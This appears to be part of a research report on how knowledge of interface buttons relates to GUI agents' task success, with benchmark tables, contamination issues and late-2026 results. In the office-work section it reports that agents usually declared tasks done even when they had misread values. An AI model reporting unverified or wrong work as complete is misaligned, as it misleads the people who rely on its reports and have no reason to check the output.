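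On whole tasks, the training did more to limit the harm from old instructions than to make them useful. Giving SAGE's version of Qwen3-VL-4B a mixture of correct and damaged steps lowered its completion rate on AndroidWorld by 2.6 points, compared with 6.8 points for the version with ordinary training. On another benchmark, MobileWorld, the steps raised the SAGE version's rate by 7.7 points and lowered the ordinary version's by 6.2.

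### When the test becomes training data

Age also affects a public benchmark because its screenshots and answers, once online, can end up in the training data of later models. A model may then recall the answer to a question about the globe without knowing anything more about travel apps. Researchers call this test contamination, and it can raise scores from one generation of models to the next without any improvement in understanding.

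*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes having seen many similar examples from having seen the test items themselves or near-copies. In a test of prior knowledge, practice on other screens of the same app is partly legitimate because the test is meant to measure knowledge of the app, but recalling the answer to a specific test question is not.

Nobody seems to have published a direct contamination audit of a GUI benchmark. The closest work is AnyAppBench, a set of live Android tasks from September 2026. In *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested 13 agents on old AndroidWorld tasks and newly written ones, first in AndroidWorld's own apps and then in other apps of the same kind.

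| Tasks | AndroidWorld's apps | New apps |
|---|---|---|
| From AndroidWorld | 46.0% | 32.7% |
| Newly written | 45.2% | 31.4% |

The agents' scores on the public tasks and on new tasks in the same apps differed by less than a point, which suggests that they hadn't mainly memorised the public tasks. The new tasks could have been slightly easier, though, which would have hidden a small effect. Scores fell by about 13 points in new apps. This suggests that agents are better adapted to AndroidWorld's apps, perhaps because developers practise on them, but those apps may also be easier to use. The finding about memorisation doesn't extend to fixed quizzes such as GUI Knowledge Bench, where a model could memorise a whole question with its answer.

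Some researchers openly train models on test screens. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026) describes a method that adapts a model to ScreenSpot-Pro and similar benchmarks using the benchmarks' screenshots and instructions, but not the correct boxes. The resulting score isn't comparable with that of a model that wasn't trained on those screens, though the method may be a sensible way to adapt a model to unfamiliar software.

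Evidence from other fields suggests the concern is realistic. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on *GSM1k*, a re-creation of a well-known set of school mathematics problems. Outsiders often can't check for overlap between training and test data. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) cites a review from October 2024 in which only 9 of 30 prominent language models came with information about it.

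Even with access to the training data, checking it for test images is harder for interfaces than for photographs. *FineVision* (2025) compared every image in its large, open training collection with those in 66 public test sets and flagged pairs with a similarity of at least 0.95. Different interface screens that look alike could exceed that threshold, while a copied test question with a redrawn screenshot might fall below it.

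Comparing old and new scores won't settle the matter either, because outdated knowledge and memory of the test can look the same. In both cases, a model does better on old public screenshots than on fresh ones from the current app. A tester could separate them by writing new questions about the old version. These scores are invented:

| Questions | App version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Public for years | Old | 90% |
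| Newly written | Old | 84% |
| Newly written | New | 75% |

If the questions are equally hard, the first drop of 6 points suggests that the model remembers the test, and the further drop of 9 points suggests that its knowledge is outdated or that the new version is harder. Testing models trained after the update would help decide between those last two explanations. The middle row requires a working copy of the old app, which can often be obtained for Android but may not be for iPhones. Lu and colleagues left old iPhone versions out of TransBench because they couldn't get them.

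## What an accuracy figure shows about autonomous use

Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most accurate of the four models tested on GUI-KRB, answered 84.8% of the questions correctly from a single screenshot. Someone deciding whether to let an agent book hotels unsupervised might find that reassuring, because the model knows most buttons, or alarming, because it is wrong about roughly one in seven. Either conclusion needs several premises besides the figure:

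- The score is close to the share of buttons that the model understands.
- The buttons in the test resemble the ones that the agent will press.
- A wrong belief about a button leads to a wrong action.
- One wrong action makes the whole task fail.
- One failed task does about as much harm as another.

Keyword marking and text labels make it uncertain how many buttons Gemini understood, and the test buttons differ from the ones an agent presses most. Xie and colleagues removed duplicate elements from GUI-KRB, so a back arrow that appears in hundreds of steps may count only once. An agent presses familiar buttons like that far more often than a song-recognition icon, so its error rate is probably lower per step than per distinct button. But an agent also has to choose the right element, which GUI-KRB marks in advance.

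### Ten steps at 84.8%

The simplest way to get from buttons to tasks is to multiply. If a task takes ten steps and the agent gets each one right with probability 0.848, its chance of getting all ten right is

$$0.848^{10} \approx 0.19.$$

An agent as accurate as Gemini would then complete about one ten-step task in five, and an agent with Qwen2-VL's 77.2% accuracy would complete about one in 13.

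This calculation assumes that errors are independent, that the agent never recovers from one, and that every step requires the tested knowledge. The table shows the effect of relaxing these assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of completing ten steps |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, no recovery, all ten steps need the knowledge | 19% |
| The model is 99% accurate in half of all apps and 70.6% in the rest | 47% |
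| The agent notices and repairs four out of five errors | 73% |
| Only three of the ten steps need the knowledge | 61% |

The second row has the same average accuracy as the first, but the errors are concentrated in unfamiliar apps. The model completes about 90% of tasks in the familiar apps and 3% in the others. This pattern is probably more realistic, since a model that is familiar with one menu in an app is likely to be familiar with the next. It also makes the average a poor guide to accuracy in any particular app.

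Recovery from errors makes the largest difference in the table, but the 73% figure is too high for older models. In the tests with false text descriptions, agents that made one wrong click almost never completed a task that needed two or more clicks.

Multiplying also counts all failures equally. Suppose one hotel-booking agent fails 20% of the time, always by giving up, while another fails only 2% of the time, but half of those failures are non-refundable $300 bookings for the wrong dates. The second agent has a much higher success rate, but its wrong bookings cost its owner an average of $3 per task.

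Results from MMBench-GUI allow a rough check of the calculation. Besides the success rate, SR, Wang and colleagues report an efficiency score, EQA, which gives each completed task credit for the steps it left unused:

$$\mathrm{EQA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in C}\left(1 - \frac{T_i}{T_{\max}}\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $C$ is the set of completed ones, $T_i$ is the number of steps task $i$ took and $T_{\max}$ is the step limit. Dividing EQA by SR gives the average share of the limit that successful runs left unused. GPT-4o, paired with the grounding model UGround, completed 47.41% of the Android tasks with an EQA of 37.19, so its successful runs used on average about 22% of the limit, or 11 of 50 steps.

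GPT-4o got 81.8% on GUI-KRB's single-screenshot questions, so the calculation predicts a success rate of about 11% ($0.818^{11}$), less than a quarter of the actual rate. The comparison is rough because the apps and inputs differ and the successful runs were probably on the shorter tasks. But longer tasks would make the prediction lower, so task length can't explain the gap. The independence and no-recovery assumptions are probably too pessimistic here.

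### Giving an agent a plan

A better way to link knowledge to action is to give an agent knowledge and count how many more tasks it completes. Shi and colleagues did this with UI-TARS-1.5-7B on OSWorld by adding a written plan to each task description. People wrote some of the plans, and GPT-4o or o3 wrote the others from the task instruction.

| What the agent received | Tasks completed on the first attempt |
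|---|---|
| Task description only | 24.81% |
| With a plan by GPT-4o | 27.59% |
| With a plan by a person | 28.20% |
| With a plan by o3 | 30.79% |

The best plans raised the success rate by 6 points, or about 22 more of OSWorld's 369 tasks. All three kinds of plan helped, so the gain is unlikely to be pure chance. The differences between the kinds of plan are less certain, since the gap between the human plans and o3's is only about ten tasks if each figure comes from a single run.

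Oddly, human plans didn't help most. If the agent lacked only the right procedure, they should have helped at least as much as the plans o3 wrote from the instruction. Perhaps o3's plans were more detailed or closer in style to the agent's training data. A plan also does some of the agent's reasoning for it, so the 6 points don't measure missing knowledge alone.

Even with the best plans, the agent failed 69% of the tasks. Shi and colleagues point out that a plan mostly supplies procedures, and that it is hard to explain in advance what particular buttons do because nobody knows which ones the agent will encounter.

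One example from Shi and colleagues shows how hard it is to attribute a failure. The agent had to turn comma-separated text into a table in LibreOffice Writer. It opened the right dialog, saw that the separator was set to tabs, and concluded that this setting suited comma-separated text. Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to missing knowledge of the separator option, and the agent did succeed when they supplied that knowledge. But the agent had read the option correctly and only needed to recognize that a tab isn't a comma, so the failure looks at least as much like a reasoning error.

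### GUI-explorer's notes in whole tasks

GUI-explorer provides a second test because its agent can run with or without its notes on what buttons do. Using GPT-4o, the agent completed 53.7% of the hardest English single-app tasks in *SPA-Bench* and 47.4% of the tasks in AndroidWorld.

GUI-explorer beat M3A, the previous best agent, by 11.7 percentage points on *SPA-Bench*. Xie and colleagues give this figure but later call the lead a 28.1% "absolute improvement". Their table lists M3A at 42.0%, so 28.1% is roughly the relative gain. On AndroidWorld, GUI-explorer led M3A by 6.9 points, or eight of 116 tasks, and Aria-UI by only three tasks.

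Removing the notes lowered performance on *SPA-Bench* by 12.2%. If that means percentage points, GUI-explorer without notes would score 41.5%, about the same as M3A, so the notes would account for its whole lead. Notes from AndroidWorld's apps gave a smaller gain of 4.3% over no notes.

Those gains may depend on very few tasks. The other agents' scores on *SPA-Bench* are all multiples of 2%, as they would be for 50 tasks, but 53.7% isn't. It matches 22 successes out of 41 tasks, and a drop of 12.2 points would leave 17. The notes would then account for a net gain of five tasks. This count is only a guess, because the 4.3% doesn't match a set of 41 tasks.

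GPT-4o failed nearly half of the *SPA-Bench* tasks even with notes from the same apps. In GUI-KRB, similar notes removed 70% of a weaker model's recorded errors. Better answers about buttons therefore don't bring a proportional gain in completed tasks.

### Thirty-nine questions turned into tasks

Shi and colleagues tested the link more directly by turning 39 quiz questions into tasks. One question showed a switch that restricts search results to Japan and asked whether the restriction was on. The matching task was to turn the restriction on, which took one click. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed, split by whether it had answered the matching question correctly.

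| Model | Completed after a right answer | Completed after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.00% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.33% | 0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 5.56% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% |
| Doubao-V-Pro | 0% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for completing a task. The low completion rates on tasks whose questions the models answered correctly clearly support "not sufficient". For "necessary", they cite Gemini's failure on every task whose question it answered incorrectly. But Gemini also failed every task whose question it answered correctly, so its failures don't show whether knowledge matters. The same is true of Doubao.

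The other three models add little evidence. GPT-5-Chat's 5.56% must be one success out of 18 or two out of 36, and 36 is more likely given how well the model does on the quiz. That would leave three tasks whose questions it had answered wrongly. A model that completes about 6% of tasks regardless of what it knows would fail all three 84% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest success rate, but if it answered 30 or 35 questions correctly, only nine or four tasks remain. At a 20% success rate, it would fail all nine by chance 13% of the time, or all four 41% of the time.

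Knowledge is probably not strictly necessary either, since an agent that doesn't know what a switch does can press it and look at the result.

It is more puzzling that the models did so badly on one-click tasks they seemed to understand. Shi and colleagues blame inaccurate pointing. That is plausible for GPT-5, which located very few elements on AutoGUI-v2, but Gemini 2.5 Pro located about two-thirds of the elements there and completed none of the one-click tasks. A mismatch in coordinate format could explain this. If a model gives coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and the program reads them as pixels, almost every click misses. Repeating the tasks with numbered labels on the controls would show whether the models knew which one to use.

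### Knowledge or pointing?

Researchers disagree about which weakness limits agents most. Shi and colleagues say it is a lack of knowledge about interfaces, while Wang and colleagues say it is grounding.

Wang's team kept GPT-4o as the planner and gave it a separate grounding model, which multiplied its success rate by 2.8. When they kept UI-TARS-1.5-7B as the grounding model and replaced its own planning with GPT-4o's, the success rate rose from 23.02% to 26.60%, a factor of only 1.15.

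These two changes aren't the same size. The first replaced a model that located 3% of targets with one that located 64%. The second replaced a model trained to operate interfaces with a general-purpose one, and nobody measured how much better GPT-4o's plans were. The experiment shows that an agent can't complete many tasks if it can't click accurately, but it doesn't show that grounding matters more than planning once an agent can click reasonably well. UI-TARS-72B-DPO located 74% of targets, 10 points more than UI-TARS-1.5-7B, but its task completion rate was only 2.3 points higher.

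The paper's text also gives GPT-4o's success rate without a grounding model as 6.13%, but its results table lists that figure as the efficiency score and the success rate as 9.35%. On tasks that involve several applications, the best agent's success rate fell to 8.78%. Wang and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to poor memory across applications and missing actions, such as switching browser tabs.

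Shi's evidence has a similar weakness, because one of the examples of missing interaction knowledge is actually a targeting error. An agent tried to copy a spreadsheet formula down a column. It correctly explained that dragging the small square at the corner of the cell would do this, but it started the drag in the wrong place.

Comparing quiz scores with task success across models doesn't settle the dispute either. The scores below come from *Mobile-Agent-v3.5*. OSWorld-Verified is a version of OSWorld that its makers released in July 2025.

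| Model | GUI Knowledge Bench | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Instruct | 75.5% | 56.5% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Instruct | 72.9% | 52.3% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B-Instruct | 54.1% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 67.8% | 33.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.5% | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.2% | 43.9% |

Within the GUI-Owl-1.5 family, models with higher quiz scores complete more tasks, but this may reflect size, since larger models tend to be better at everything. The relation is weaker between families. Qwen3-VL-8B scored higher on the quiz than GUI-Owl-1.5-2B but completed fewer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed more tasks than the largest GUI-Owl model, despite scoring 9 points lower on the quiz. Someone choosing a model for an agent would learn more from the task scores.

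A study from June 2026 suggests that the main weakness depends on the software. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, examined the failures of GPT-5.4-mini and sorted them into four kinds:

- In a cognitive failure, the agent misunderstands the goal, the next step or whether it has finished.
- In visual state misunderstanding, it misreads the screen, for example by treating a closed menu as open.
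- In hidden operation blindness, it misses a command that isn't visible until something else reveals it, such as an item in a right-click menu.
- In a grounding error, it chooses the right target and clicks in the wrong place.

A language model assigned the labels, and one run could receive several. Grounding errors were most common on WebForge, a set of web tasks, at 70.0%. On AgentNetBench, which scores single actions on recorded screens, misreading the screen was the most common error, at 45.1%.

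On OSWorld, hidden operations were the third most common failure, at 67.1%, behind cognitive failures at 82.6% and misread screens at 73.1%, although Choi and colleagues call hidden operations the dominant failure. Grounding errors were the least common, at 27.5%. On websites, where most controls are visible, hidden operations accounted for only 8.0%.

Hidden operations are the closest of the four to prior-knowledge errors, because using a command that isn't visible requires prior knowledge of it. In one case, the agent needed to create a bookmark folder and pressed Ctrl+Shift+B, which shows or hides the bookmarks bar. It probably associated the shortcut with the wrong function.

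Supplying past experience didn't always fix such errors. When Choi's team gave the agent full screenshots from earlier successful runs, cognitive failures fell to 75.0%, but hidden-operation failures rose to 78.8% and grounding errors to 36.1%. The team thinks irrelevant parts of the screenshots distracted the agent. Small crops around the relevant control raised the task success rate by a third compared with full screenshots.

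These studies suggest that general-purpose models such as GPT-4o could barely click the right target in 2025, so fixing that produced the largest gain. As pointing improved, planning and knowledge of hidden commands seem to have become more important on the desktop, while small targets remained a problem on websites. A claim about the main bottleneck therefore needs to specify the model, date and kind of software.

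### Success rates in late 2026

Agents have improved enormously since the GUI-KRB tests. The table lists some of the strongest published results, with human scores where they are available.

| Test | System | Score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | GUI-explorer with GPT-4o, May 2025 | 47.4% | 80.0% |
| AndroidWorld | MAI-UI-235B-A22B, listed in February 2026 | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Claude Fable 5, August 2026 | 86.0% | 72.4% |
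| OSWorld-Verified | Intelligence-Indeed Agent, August 2026 | 90.2% | 72.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0, whole tasks | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 41.7% | |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 72.6% | |
| Office work in a browser | GPT-6 Astra and two others, December 2026 | 98% | |

The OSWorld-Verified scores come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results. Claude Fable 5 worked through the screen, without a separate channel for code or the accessibility tree. The human score, listed in gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*, matches the one published with the original OSWorld in 2024. The tasks have changed since then, so the comparison between agents and people is approximate. The comparison also doesn't show that agents are better than people at their own jobs, because an accountant who uses the same spreadsheet every day would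 know it far better than a test volunteer.

Under the multiplication model, Fable 5's 86.0% is hard to reconcile with the error rates of early 2025. If a typical task took 15 steps, the agent would have to get each step right, or repair it, about 99% of the time. It may still misunderstand more than 1% of buttons and recover, or avoid them by typing commands. Only a new run of the GUI-KRB questions would give a current error rate.

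Longer tasks are still much harder. Epoch AI reports that OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, each with many checkpoints, and that the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. According to AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 passed every checkpoint on 41.7% of the tasks (45 of 108).

OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Powerdrill, a software company, describes this as a partial score on an offline set of the tasks, so it can't be compared with Fable 5.1's 41.7%. An agent's partial score can be much higher than its completion rate. If every task had 20 checkpoints and an agent passed each with an independent probability of 95%, it would earn 95% of the partial credit but complete 36% of the tasks. For a user who wants a finished report, the completion rate is usually more relevant.

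Shorter office work is close to solved. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) tested agents on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, where they could use only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. Several models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, lost no points through errors in browser actions. Most of the remaining losses came from misread values, so most were probably not caused by a model not knowing what a button does.

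The agents usually reported the work as done even when they had misread something. At 98% accuracy, such errors are uncommon, but they matter for unsupervised use because a person who relies on the agent's report has no reason to check the spreadsheet that contains a wrong number.

Scoring only the final result can also hide errors made during the task. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided over 300 desktop tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals and had language models judge each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on ordinary OSWorld, and mistaken clicks were still among the failures. The 83.4% is also the published OSWorld-Verified score of the older Opus 4.8, so the comparison may mix two models. A lower score on *OSWorld-Pro* doesn't always mean worse work, because an agent that skips a subgoal may still have reached the right result by another route.

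### Purchases, questions and repeat runs

Quizzes about buttons and standard task benchmarks both leave out much of what an owner needs to know before leaving an agent alone, most clearly how bad a mistake would be. GUI-KRB counts a wrong answer about a "Share" button the same as one about "Delete account". Task benchmarks run in test environments that researchers can reset, so a mistaken purchase has no lasting effect. A check of only the final currency setting would also pass an agent that changed the prices to yen as asked but cancelled a booking in the process. Benchmarks would be more useful if they recorded every change the agent made and counted the ones nobody asked for.

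An accuracy figure also doesn't show whether an agent asks for help when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose an agent would be wrong about 15 of 100 buttons. If it asked its owner about 12 of those 15, and about ten it would have gotten right, it would act alone on the other 78 and be wrong about three. If it never asked, it would be wrong about 15. Its score would be the same in both cases on a quiz that requires an answer to every question.

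The closest evidence comes from the 54 OSWorld-G instructions whose target isn't on the screen. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* reports that GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Instruct correctly declined 70.4% of them, while the version trained to reason at length declined only 5.6%. On GUI Knowledge Bench, the two versions scored 75.5% and 73.4%. Models with nearly equal GUI knowledge can therefore differ widely in how often they decline when they should. Declining when the target is missing is also easier than recognising that a visible button might not do what it seems to do, or that the owner's request is ambiguous.

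Many published scores also don't measure reliability over repeated runs. Yutori's table lists a standard deviation of 0.0 for Claude Fable 5, but it also lists only one run, which can't show consistency. An 86% success rate could mean that the agent always completes 86% of the tasks and never completes the rest, or that it completes each task 86% of the time. In the second case, an agent given the same job on ten days would have only a 22% chance of succeeding on all ten. The first kind of agent is easier to use safely, because a trial would show which jobs to give it.

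Artificial Analysis found that weaker models fail consistently when they repeat its office tasks, which is closer to the first case. This is some evidence against the compounding calculation's assumption that errors are independent, but it doesn't show whether the strongest models' rare errors follow the same pattern.

Rare errors are also hard to measure. If an agent completes $n$ independent runs without a serious mistake, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of serious mistakes is about $3/n$. An agent with a perfect score on all 369 OSWorld tasks could still make a serious mistake in about one run in 120. To show that a hotel agent makes a wrong booking less than once in 1,000 runs, a tester would need about 3,000 runs with no wrong bookings, on bookings like those the agent will handle.
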